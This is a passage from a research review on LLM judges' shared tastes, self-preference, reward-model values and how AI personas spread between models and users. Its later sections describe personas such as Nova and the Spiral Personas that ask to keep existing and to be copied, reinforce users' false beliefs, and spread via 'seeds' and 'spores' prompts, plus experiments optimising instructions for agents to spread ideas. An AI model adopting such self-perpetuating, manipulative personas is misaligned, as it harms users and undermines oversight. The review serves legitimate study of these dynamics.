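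Claims about what the majority preferred had little effect on the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues added sentences such as one claiming that 90% of people preferred a particular answer. They count a judge as biased if it reacts wrongly to at least 5 prompts in 100 beyond chance, with statistical confidence. None of the 2026 LLM judges met that definition, either for majority claims or for the names of famous models. One of these judges, Qwen3.8-27B, changed 6 verdicts in 100, whereas two typed decision models built from it changed 26 and 27.

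De Marzo and colleagues found much stronger conformity when agents had to choose between opinions. The two findings are compatible, because a judge comparing two answers has more information to use than an agent asked to take a side. Together, they suggest that claims of popularity will matter more for value statements than for answers a rater can check.

The judges also tended to fail on the same material. Across the perturbed prompts, what changed the verdicts of typed decision models correlated at 0.95 with what changed those of the 2026 LLM judges. Writing that misleads one judge will therefore often mislead another, even one built by a different company. This matters for the spread of a style because raters can share errors as well as good judgement.

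### AI–AI bias

The best-known evidence of shared preferences among LLMs comes from *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether LLMs choose a product, research paper or film more often when an LLM wrote its description. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote descriptions. Each model then chose between a human description and an LLM description, with all five models, including itself, as the LLM writer in turn. This gives 25 combinations of writer and selector for each kind of item.

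The human texts were descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. For products, GPT-4 extracted the facts from the human description without the sales language, and each model wrote a new description from those facts and the title. For papers, the models read everything except the abstract and wrote their own. The researchers told the models to match the length of the human abstract, because otherwise the models wrote two to three times as much. For films, the models got only the title and year and had to rely on what they had learned in training.

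The selectors were not told who had written each text. In *AI AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), they were asked to recommend a product even if the options were "more or less functionally identical". For papers, they were asked which one better suited a literature review. Every pair appeared in both orders.

Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, faced the same choices for texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, also without knowing who wrote each text. The table shows the share of choices that went to the model-written text.

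| Items | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The human ratings help test whether the models preferred GPT-4's descriptions because they were better. If they were, people should have preferred them too, and any further preference among models would be a bias. The evidence for bias is strong for products, where people mostly chose the human text and the models mostly chose GPT-4's. It is weaker for papers, where both groups leaned the same way, and for GPT-3.5's film summaries there was no gap between people and models. Six readers per kind of item is also a small sample for judging what people like, and Laurito and colleagues call their human results preliminary.

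Poor human writing is another possible explanation. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered critics in *Reply to Yu et al* by pointing out that online sellers often hire professionals to write descriptions and that academics take great care over their abstracts. The texts were therefore a fair sample of what an LLM assistant would encounter in practice.

LLM judges also preferred AI text in studies of other kinds of writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people's ratings of human and AI stories differed significantly on only two of 11 aspects of creativity, both in favour of the AI stories. An LLM judge strongly favoured the AI stories, and on some aspects gave them all the same score, even though they came from different models. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that judges preferred model-written summaries to human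 ones, including summaries by models smaller than the judge. The preference was stronger when the two summaries shared less wording.

Authorship labels can reverse this preference. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 13 models compared literary passages. They chose the AI-written passage 29.8% of the time when both labels were correct, but 64.1% when the AI passage carried a human label. People also favoured the human label, but less than half as strongly. AI–AI bias is thus a response to the prose, and it can coexist with a prejudice against AI authors. On a site where every author is supposed to be an agent, all posts in effect carry the same label, so differences in ratings would come from the prose.

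### Testing for an own-model premium

In the subtitle of the 2024 version of their study, Laurito and colleagues wrote that LLMs favour "their own" content. In the 2025 version, they referred instead to content generated by LLMs, which is a weaker claim and the one the experiment supports. A model may often choose its own text only because all models tend to choose that text. To show that a model favours its own text more than others do, researchers have to compare how often it and other models choose that text.

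Żatuchin did this in October 2026 with the original data, which contain 21,828 valid choices. Once the general appeal of each writer's text and each selector's leniency are removed, the premium equals the average of the five combinations in which a model judged its own text, minus the average of the other twenty. The premium was +0.013 for products (0.788 − 0.775), −0.010 for papers and +0.054 for films. The pooled estimate was +0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046.

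To test whether chance could produce such a figure, Żatuchin reassigned the selectors' names in all 120 possible ways and found that 17 of them gave a pooled premium at least as large as the real one. Across the three kinds of item, each model's texts formed a separate set, making 15 sets in total. In only four of these did the model that wrote the texts choose them more often than the other selectors did. By contrast, every selector preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time. They chose GPT-3.5's descriptions 55% to 76% of the time.

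A more conventional analysis, which treats each choice as independent evidence, would have found a highly significant premium in the same choices. But the results varied from one run to the next. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, for example, three runs gave 54%, 66% and 70%. Żatuchin's test allows for this variation by treating each combination of writer and selector as the unit, rather than each choice.

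Position bias can also distort the result for a single combination. If a model picks the first text in 80% of cases regardless of content, and picks the model-written text in 90% of the rest, its measured preference for model-written text is just 58%, because each pair appears in both orders. Similarly, Llama 3.1 chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time among products where its choice did not depend on order. Position bias could therefore have hidden a premium. However, in the four sets of results with enough detail to check, removing the choices that depended on order barely changed the average difference between own and other selectors.

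The design had a 97% chance of detecting a pooled premium of 0.05 and an 80% chance for 0.034. It could easily have missed smaller ones. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't establish how current models behave. Żatuchin also runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands, and acknowledges that it matters to this business whether models share one taste. The underlying data are public, and Żatuchin's reconstruction matches all 75 published values.

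Another limit of the experiment is that every choice was between a model's text and a person's. Raters in a population of agents must instead choose between their own prose and another model's.

### Studies that find self-preference or family preference

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures a preference for other models in the judge's family.

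Awuni and colleagues measured favouritism by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen answers won 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a gap of 7.6 points. Yi answers won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also a gap of 7.6 points. The gap was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average across all four was 6.7. Comparing a judge's support for its own model's answers with its support for the others is misleading, because Qwen wrote the best answers in the group and Yi the worst. By that measure, Qwen seemed heavily biased, at +0.160, and Yi not at all, at −0.004.

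This average, 0.067, is the same statistic as Żatuchin's premium and lies above the interval Żatuchin found. The effect is hard to attribute to answer quality. Two researchers, working blind, agreed on the better answer for 266 pairs. On the subset that Awuni and colleagues could match to the judges' verdicts, accounting for the human choice did not reduce the family effect.

The older judges in this study had a severe position bias, reversing 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted each reversal as a tie, which cancels the effect of position but also discards any preference that the bias masked. The lift might therefore be larger among judges without this bias.

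Spiliopoulou and colleagues separated bias from quality with human scores. Human raters and nine LLM judges scored 5,364 answers by the same nine models on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + self-bias (own answers) + family bias (relatives' answers)

In an illustrative example, a judge multiplies the human score by 0.8 (the slope) and adds 0.25 if the answer is its own (the self-bias). For two answers that people score at 0.5, it gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other. In the real data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two earlier Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The biases were small, but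 so was the gap between leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by 0.02, about the size of the measured self-bias.

This regression does not control for tastes that LLM judges share with each other but not with people. If all the LLM judges liked GPT-4o's style more than the human raters did, GPT-4o would look biased towards itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the human scores with the average scores of LLM judges from a family they had removed from the comparison. The self-bias estimates stayed similar, so shared taste probably does not explain all of the bias.

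*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of three models as the standard. It measures favouritism as how often a judge prefers its own answer minus how often the panel prefers that answer. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, chose its own answers over Llama's 52.3% of the time. This looked like favouritism because the Llama judge chose them less often, but the panel chose them 54.5% of the time, so Qwen showed no favouritism by this measure.

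By this measure, small models looked far more biased than large ones. Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters scored 41.7 points, and the version with 14 billion scored 2.1. Some of that difference may come from poor judging rather than bias. A judge that guesses will choose its own answer half the time, so if the panel chose that answer only 8% of the time, guessing alone would produce a score of 42.

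To find the source of the preference, Chen and colleagues also had another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style. The self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. For Qwen2.5 7B, a humorous rewrite cut it from 8.4 points to 5.9. The content changed little, so a good part of the self-preference in these models was a preference for style. Another model that imitated a persona would therefore gain some of the same advantage.

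Żatuchin also applied the premium calculation to results from Tan and colleagues (2024), who studied four models answering questions. Each model saw one passage from a search and one that a model had written, and the researchers recorded which passage its answer followed. This gives the premium of 0.148 used as an example in the previous section, but it may reflect agreement between the passage's claims and the model's own answer rather than a preference for the prose. Passages by related models had almost as large an advantage as the model's own. With only four models, one of the 24 possible arrangements of names would produce a result this strong by chance.

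Self-preference appears in image captioning too. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 54,000 captions and score one another's work. After they adjusted for how severely each model scored and how good its captions were, every model's scores for its own captions were above average. But they express the result in standard deviations, so a very small preference can look large if the judges otherwise agree.

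Other results are mixed. Żatuchin's literature review includes a study in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. In another study in the review, a stricter test confirmed only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference. Some models and families do seem to favour their own output, usually by a few percentage points, but there is no good reason to assume that an untested model does.

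### Familiarity and self-recognition

A judge could favour its own prose because it recognises the prose as its own. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) linked self-recognition to self-preference in a study of three models judging summaries. Two later studies, also in Żatuchin's review, found that ten models could not consistently recognise their own writing. A third study found that telling a judge a text is its own can shift the score, but this is a response to the label, and few raters would see one.

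Wataoka and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for self-preference that doesn't require a judge to recognise its own output. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, or piece of text, and the researchers found that judges gave higher scores to text they assigned a higher probability, whoever had written it. A model's own output tends to score well because it is made of tokens the model considered likely. Text from a related model with similar training tends to score well for the same reason, so on this account self-preference and family preference both come from a preference for familiar text.

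Awuni and colleagues tested the idea by recording the probability each judge assigned to each answer. Judges assigned the typical token a probability of about 0.50 when the answer came from their own model family and 0.25 when it came from another. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The remaining effect was still statistically significant.

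The drop doesn't prove that familiarity causes high ratings. Good answers may be easier to predict because they are clear, or similar training may make a judge both expect certain answers and value them. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. But the fine-tuning results of Chen and colleagues fit the familiarity explanation. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations, self-preference was 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 in the versions that the two companies had trained on different data.

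### Consequences for a mixed population

Shared taste and the own-model premium can favour different writers, so which style spreads depends on the relative size of the two effects. In Laurito and colleagues' data, the most and least popular writers were 18 to 26 points apart, depending on the kind of item, while even the upper end of Żatuchin's interval for the premium is under 5 points. With effects of these sizes, the best-liked prose would spread from any starting share, and it would make little difference which models did the rating. Consistent with this, a more recent web search study in Żatuchin's review found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared about four-fifths of their preferences about how web pages present their content.

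A judge's premium for its own family becomes important when two styles are almost equally popular. Averaged over all four judges of Awuni and colleagues, Qwen answers won 56.3% of the available support, Llama answers 51.7% and Yi answers 44.0%. The gap of 12 points between Qwen and Yi is larger than the average family lift of 6.7, so Qwen's style would beat Yi's from any starting share of the population. The gap between Qwen and Llama is only 4.6 points. By the threshold formula of the previous section, Qwen's style would need about 16% of the population to grow and would lose to Llama's below that. These figures are rough because answers from all four families competed in the experiment, and they differed in quality as well as style. But rival commercial models are often closer than Qwen and Llama. On AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard, Awuni and colleagues found a typical gap of about one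 point between neighbours in the top ten.

When a single judge grades everything in training, models from its own family get a scoring advantage, however rare they are. If a developer used a Yi judge to compare Yi and Llama answers, training would shift the model further towards Yi's style than it would with a mixed panel of judges.

If raters favour their own model's text because it is familiar, they would also favour other text that resembles what they have learned to expect, including text from a rival company's model trained on similar data. As models learn from one another's output, raters should favour their own model less and increasingly agree on a common style. An unusual persona would then be at a disadvantage with all of them.

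Familiarity could also grow during a session. A language model predicts a phrase more easily once the phrase has appeared in its context, so an agent that has just read twenty posts in one voice may rate the twenty-first more highly. A persona would then earn better ratings because it was common, even if the rater never saw a vote count. This is a conjecture, which researchers could test by having agents rate the same post after reading different feeds.

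Preferences about formatting should have a different result, because any model can write headings and bullet points, whatever its persona. Agents with quite different voices and values could all adopt the layout that judges reward, and then no persona would gain on the others. The layout could help a persona spread only if some agents adopted it and others did not.

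## Which values and identity claims raters prefer

A persona's values and its account of itself distinguish it from other personas far more than layout does, so it could become more common if raters prefer them. The clearest evidence that raters prefer some values to others comes from reward models.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing LLM, called the base model. Christian and colleagues asked whether the base model's values persist after training on preferences. In an earlier study, they had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one based on Meta's Llama favored variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

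The 2026 study tested whether this difference was general, using four reward models based on Gemma and six based on Llama. The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared how the models ranked words from a dictionary psychologists compiled. The dictionary sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

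When asked about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The reversal matters because a model that simply scored the word "success" highly would have done so for both questions.

Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.40 to 0.43. If both families follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random member of the higher family scores higher than a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a good deal.

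Llama-based models also favor communion over agency, but less strongly than Gemma-based models do. Within the vocabulary that the models share, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Llama-based models included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models. A persona that talks about friendship might therefore do well with both families, while one that talks about independence might do better with Llama than with Gemma. This extrapolates from single words, although Christian and colleagues report similar patterns in longer answers from their earlier study.

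A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models favoured words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The other differences may partly reflect a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

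### From pretraining to the reward model

To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues measured how likely two of the base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, were to produce the same words. The split between agency and communion appeared in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions, so it existed before Google and Meta trained the models to follow instructions.

The researchers then ran the exponential reward formula backwards. Given the probabilities that two models assign to a token, p and q, the formula yields the reward that would turn the first model into the second. Apart from constants, it is log q − log p. The trouble is that this difference can be huge for junk. A token with a probability of one in a trillion in one model and one in a billion in the other gets 6.9, though neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied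 the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The junk token now scores almost zero, while a token that rises from 10% to 40% scores 0.35. In a test on a copy of Gemma trained to answer with ten words about authority, the measure recovered all ten.

Among 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score for the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" ranked above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with one billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to widen as the models got larger.

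Preference data can narrow the gap. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early on, then stopped closing about a third of the way through training. During the early narrowing, Llama's scores rose for words such as "marriages" and "families", and Gemma's rose for "choice".

In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from another collection, the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the amount of data increased. The researchers estimate that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 preferences or more. The choice of collection had little effect.

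A third base model, Qwen 2.5 3B, leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma and still differed from Llama at the largest amount of data. Two reward models from other developers also still differed clearly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's language ability, and may have preserved its values too.

These experiments did not include training a chatbot on the reward models' scores, so the size of the effect on a finished persona is unknown. The direction is easier to predict, because reward training raises the probability of whatever scores well. A developer who chooses a base model for a reward model is therefore also choosing, to some extent, which values training will strengthen. The results also resemble the familiarity effect among LLM judges, since words to which a base model assigns high probability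 tend to score well with a reward model built on it.

### Moral positions, refusals and hedging

LLM judges compare whole arguments, which makes their values harder to isolate. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) gave five models questions on which people disagree. In one, a virus threatens to paralyse four patients, and bone marrow from one could save the others, but donating it would paralyse the donor. Each model answered the questions itself and could choose a neutral answer. It also judged short arguments for the two sides, both written by another copy of the same model, and could declare a tie.

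The models took sides much more often when they compared arguments than when they answered questions themselves. Their verdicts were often utilitarian, for example in favour of saving more lives. On scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, they tended to favour "no".

A model that stays neutral with users could therefore still pass a moral position to other models through its ratings, and a developer who checked only its answers would miss this. But some of the verdicts probably reflect how well the copy argued each side. When judges scored the arguments separately, they often gave equal marks to two well-made arguments. GPT-4o gave very low scores to a bare "yes" or "no", which suggests it was not simply rewarding a stance. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

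In a study of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B rated ethical refusals, which cite harm or social norms, more favourably than human users did. This gap did not appear for refusals that cited a technical limit, such as a lack of live data. A cautious persona might therefore gain more from model ratings than from human ones.

Hedging, by contrast, has lowered ratings from LLM judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that they were biased against answers containing phrases that signal how sure the writer is. Human judges were barely affected, with an accuracy of 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. The study used factual questions with reference answers, and its LLM judges are now old. The penalty may not apply when an agent says it cannot tell whether it has experiences, because no judge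 can look up the answer.

### Claims to be conscious or to be a tool

No published experiment seems to have tested whether adding a claim to be conscious, or to be a mere tool, changes how LLM judges score an otherwise identical answer. The nearest test, *The Silent Judge* (2025), attached a source label to each of two explanations or stories and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between them. Both judges favoured text labelled as an expert's, followed by a human's, an LLM's and an unknown author's. The experimenters added those labels, whereas a claim such as "I am only a tool" is part of the answer itself, and a judge might reward it as honest or mark it down as irrelevant.

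*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured how often 115 models denied being conscious and attributed the denials to training. Models that tended to deny consciousness still favoured themes such as erasure and liminal spaces, but avoided the vocabulary of consciousness. If their ratings followed the same pattern, they would mark down a post that claimed consciousness outright but reward one that evoked it through imagery. This is only a guess, because Radharapu and colleagues found that a model's answers can differ from its judgments.

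The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers could make four versions of several hundred answers, each with one added sentence saying that the author is conscious, that the author is a tool without experiences, that the author does not know whether it is conscious, or something unrelated of the same length. Judges from several model families would then compare pairs of versions, seeing each pair in both orders. For each judge, about 780 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a 55 to 45 preference.

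Half of the answers should respond to questions about the author's nature and half to ordinary requests, where self-description is a digression. The researchers should also vary what the prompt tells the judge about its own identity, because in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models' preferences tended to follow the identity they were assigned. If every model family favoured the same version, that would be a shared taste, but if each favoured the version closest to its own usual self-description, the effect would be more like a model's preference for its own outputs.

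### Nova and Stella

Even a clear result from that experiment would not show which identity claims spread, because a persona can be copied without being liked. Raymond Douglas, who writes about the evolution of AI personas, has argued that the most talkative ones have an advantage. People post and discuss striking chatbot personas online. Some of this text enters the training data of later models, and it also changes what users expect an AI to say, both of which make the same personas more likely to appear again.

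Douglas gives the example of Nova, a name that often came up when chatbots told users that they wanted to keep existing and wanted people to spread the word. Douglas contrasts Nova with an imaginary persona, Stella, which also believes it is conscious but tells the user it isn't and asks for the conversation to be deleted. Stella could already be appearing without anyone knowing, while Nova leaves transcripts that later models learn from.

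This argument holds even if no one approves of Nova. The number of copies a text produces is its number of readers multiplied by the share who copy it. Notoriety increases the number of readers, and a request to be copied may increase the share who copy. Approval helps only if it moves the text up a feed or makes readers more willing to imitate it. For example, a notorious post seen by 1,000 agents and copied by 1% of them would produce ten copies, while a well-liked post seen by 100 and copied by 5% would produce five.

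Douglas's main evidence is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became infamous in 2023 and, according to Douglas, later appeared in Llama models. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) provides a corpus of 4,536 fairy tales by 12 models for studying such transfers. Some tales come from models with an empty system prompt and others from models with Bing's leaked instructions. Because those instructions describe Sydney, a model could follow them without having learned the persona in training. A model that behaves like Sydney when its prompt gives only the name would be better evidence.

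### Spiral Personas and their human carriers

In 2025, many people helped AI personas spread. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), Adele Lopez went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of online accounts, mostly on Reddit, looking for people who said they had "awakened" an AI. The personas wrote obsessively about spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness, and Lopez named them Spiral Personas. Their users posted manifestos, founded forums and campaigned for AI rights. They also shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", which are records that let a particular persona continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half the attempts worked.

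Lopez considers most of these personas parasitic because they reinforced their users' false beliefs while causing more such personas to appear. Lopez also takes seriously the possibilities that they are potential friends with human-like wants or that they are attempting a takeover, and thinks the parasitism most likely emerged without malice.

It is unclear how much of the spread came from copying. The vast majority of cases began with ChatGPT 4o, and the number of cases surged at the start of April 2025, days after an update to that model. Some users were upset to find that other people's AIs had produced what they thought were their own insights. These facts suggest that the themes arose separately in many conversations, from the default habits of one model. The seeds and spores are better evidence of transmission, since they could bring out the personas in models that rarely produced them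 unprompted.

One commenter objected to the comparison with parasites. The commenter thought "misguided altruism" was a better description, because people who believe that a sentient being is in trouble have an ordinary reason to post its words. The commenter also thought Lopez's approach resembled an account of Christianity as an infectious text that never mentions what Christians believe. Another commenter defended the approach, arguing that the personas that spread will claim to be sentient whether or not they are. The first replied that this prediction already relies on a theory of what moves people. Lopez agreed that altruism played a part, but also blamed the inflated sense of importance that the personas gave their users.

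The first commenter's point limits what we can learn from this case about agents that rate one another. People decided which outputs to post, and they carried messages between chatbots even when two AIs seemed to be talking to each other. They liked the chance to help a new kind of mind, or to feel special for having found one. An LLM rater might not respond to either. The case is good evidence that a persona can move between models as plain text and that claims of sentience can lead people to spread it, but it doesn't show how an AI would vote on those claims. It also includes only Novas, because Lopez found the personas through public posts.

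Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* discusses the case and treats the underlying pattern of ideas, not the persona, as what replicates. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it spread at the user's expense. Ruining a user's life hinders a pattern that depends on a long relationship with that user, but not one that passes directly between AIs. Douglas expected requests for continuity and AI rights to persist across models, and decorative features such as spirals to drift. Douglas also predicted that different routes of transmission would produce distinct strains, and wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, this would be evidence against strong selection.

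A commenter on that essay pointed out that new cases seemed to stop appearing at scale once 4o was gone, and explained this by saying that a model trained for engagement or upvotes will learn to produce vaguely spiritual text for users who respond to it. This explains the timing better than contagion does, and it involves ratings, though they came from people. People also copied and altered seeds and posts, and some of these spread further than others, which is enough for a form of cultural evolution. Another commenter argued that the personas do not evolve at all, because training shapes a model's weights and the weights do not reproduce, but this applies only to the weights and not to the seeds and posts.

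### Spread without human carriers

Agents can pass on ideas without people's help. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a belief or goal with instructions to spread it, and let it exchange messages with others. Some models adopted the idea and passed it on, while others refused. To find effective instructions, the researchers had an LLM repeatedly rewrite the ones that had spread the idea best. Themes of consciousness, persistence and resonance kept appearing in the rewrites, largely regardless of what the idea was about. These themes resemble those of the Spiral Personas, but the LLM that rewrote the instructions may have introduced them because it associates such language with spreading ideas.

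The ideas also changed as agents passed them on. In one chain, a message about AI rights gradually lost its position on rights and kept only a practice of treating the next mind as real. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents restating a message in their own words often shifted it towards something they found more palatable. Cultural attraction theory describes this kind of drift, which can happen without any voting.

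These experiments tested requests to be copied, not ratings. In a simulated version of Moltbook, the same method failed to produce an idea that spread well through posts. Agents were more suspicious of social media than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea. The researchers found no very successful case of spread on the real site either. In the direct-message experiments, adding a short warning to an agent's instructions prevented nearly all spread. Some of the agents that refused called the request social engineering. On a site with votes, a persona that openly asks to be copied may therefore get fewer upvotes and be seen by fewer agents.

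## How agents copy names, wording and conventions

Agents can also pick up names and phrases from one another without being asked to or scored on the result. A study of ratings needs this ordinary copying as a baseline to isolate what ratings add. The best evidence from outside the laboratory is the wiki study by De Marzo and colleagues.

### Copying on a public wiki

In June 2026, AI agents taking a timed test left notes for one another on a small public wiki. The site had no votes or scores. The agents kept no memory after the test, so one group could pass things to the next only through the wiki's pages. The logs show what each agent wrote and what it could have read beforehand. De Marzo and colleagues used them to trace where the agents behind 1,201 handles, or self-chosen usernames, chose to write, what names they used and how they worded their messages.

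The only overview of the site was a feed of recent edits. When agents added to a page they had not edited before, 89% of the time that page appeared in the last 100 lines of the feed. Agents chose a page that filled a fifth of those lines about a fifth of the time. The number of past writers mattered much less. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, one with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to be chosen next as one with a single line. Among pages equally visible in the feed, having a few past writers roughly doubled a page's chances, but having fifty did not raise them further.

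In a simulation by De Marzo and colleagues, visibility alone produced some very crowded pages, because every edit moved a page back to the top of the feed. The simulated agents opened a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked one of the last 100 lines at random. At least 20 handles gathered on 2.8% of the simulated pages, compared with 3.1% of pages on the real wiki. A busy thread on an agent forum is therefore weak evidence that agents like its content.

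The agents built usernames such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08 from capitalised pieces, using 256 different pieces 4,128 times in total. Newcomers used a piece about as often as it appeared in the last 30 usernames, so if six of those included "Scout", about one newcomer in five used it too. The 30 usernames before those had far less influence, with a coefficient of 0.19 against 0.83 for the latest 30. The common pieces changed within days, from "Watcher" on 17 June to "Scout" on 20 June.

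In the neutral model that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to these names, newcomers copy each piece from one of the last 30 names or, 7% of the time, invent a new one. The model produced 252 different pieces, the most popular of which appeared in 477 handles. The most popular real piece, "Open", appeared in 432. These two figures were bound to be close because the researchers chose the 7% rate to make them match. The model also reproduced the popularity of all the other pieces, which is a better test.

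Similar names don't prove copying, because agents that received the same task at the same time might have thought of them independently, especially if part of the name referred to the task, as "OECD" probably did. The wording of messages is stronger evidence, because agents had coined some of the terms on the wiki and a newcomer was unlikely to come up with those without seeing them.

De Marzo and colleagues compared 17 pairs of competing forms. Two pairs were coined names, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. Seven were near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon", and eight were typographic habits, such as "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed". In every group, the chance that an agent picked a given form the first time it needed one rose almost in proportion to that form's share of the examples on the page. The slope was 0.94 for coined names, 0.86 for typographic habits and 0.79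 for near-synonyms, where 1 means exact proportion.

The groups differed more clearly when a page showed only one form. Agents that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, and agents that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. Adding these rates for the two forms in a pair gives an average of 0.09 for coined names, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for typographic habits. The rates reflect the agents' own habits, which pull a form towards the same long-run share whatever its starting share. If personas behave like wording, exposure should matter most for a persona's new vocabulary and least for things the model does anyway, such as using bullet points.

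Agents responded most to the page in front of them. In 348 cases, the majority form on the page differed from the majority form among recent messages, and the agent followed the page 72% of the time. When the page conflicted with an agent's own earlier choice, the agent followed the page 77% of the time for near-synonyms and about half the time for coined names and typographic habits.

As a result, wording was fairly consistent within each page of the wiki but differed between pages. Two messages were 19 percentage points more likely to use the same form if they were on the same page. A simulation in which agents only copied and fell back on habits gave a gap of 15 points.

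The logs don't record which of the visible texts an agent read, and some agents may have used more than one handle. Errors in measuring exposure usually flatten the estimated response, so individual agents may have followed the majority more strongly than these slopes suggest.

Agents can also learn conventions that they do not invent themselves. In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a fictional medical emergency in which every character they sent used up time. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 developed a shorthand that people could not understand, but only when the agents could discuss earlier rounds between attempts. Two weaker models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, did not develop one. The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen the shorthand in use but not the discussions that defined it. Newcomers learned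 the shorthand, even when they were built on weaker models. A persona could likewise spread to models that would not produce it unprompted.

### Where agents copy more than in proportion

The wiki agents' shared wording was a by-product of answering questions. When an experiment asks agents only to pick a side, their chance of choosing the majority option is higher than the share of agents who already hold it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026), tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. As in the experiments on opinions, agents saw everyone else's choice and chose again one at a time, but the two options were arbitrary. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* notes that the agents were neither rewarded for agreeing nor told to agree.

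Most of the models fitted the same tanh curve as in those experiments, but without the bias h. If we plot this curve against A's share, its slope at an even split is k, the pull of the majority. Proportional copying has a slope of 1, so an agent with k above 1 exaggerates small majorities. With k = 2, for example, an agent that sees 70% support for an option chooses it 83% of the time. It chooses the majority option more often than proportional copying would until support reaches about 98%. Above that, it chooses the option slightly less often, because it makes the opposite choice about 2% of the time even when everyone else agrees.

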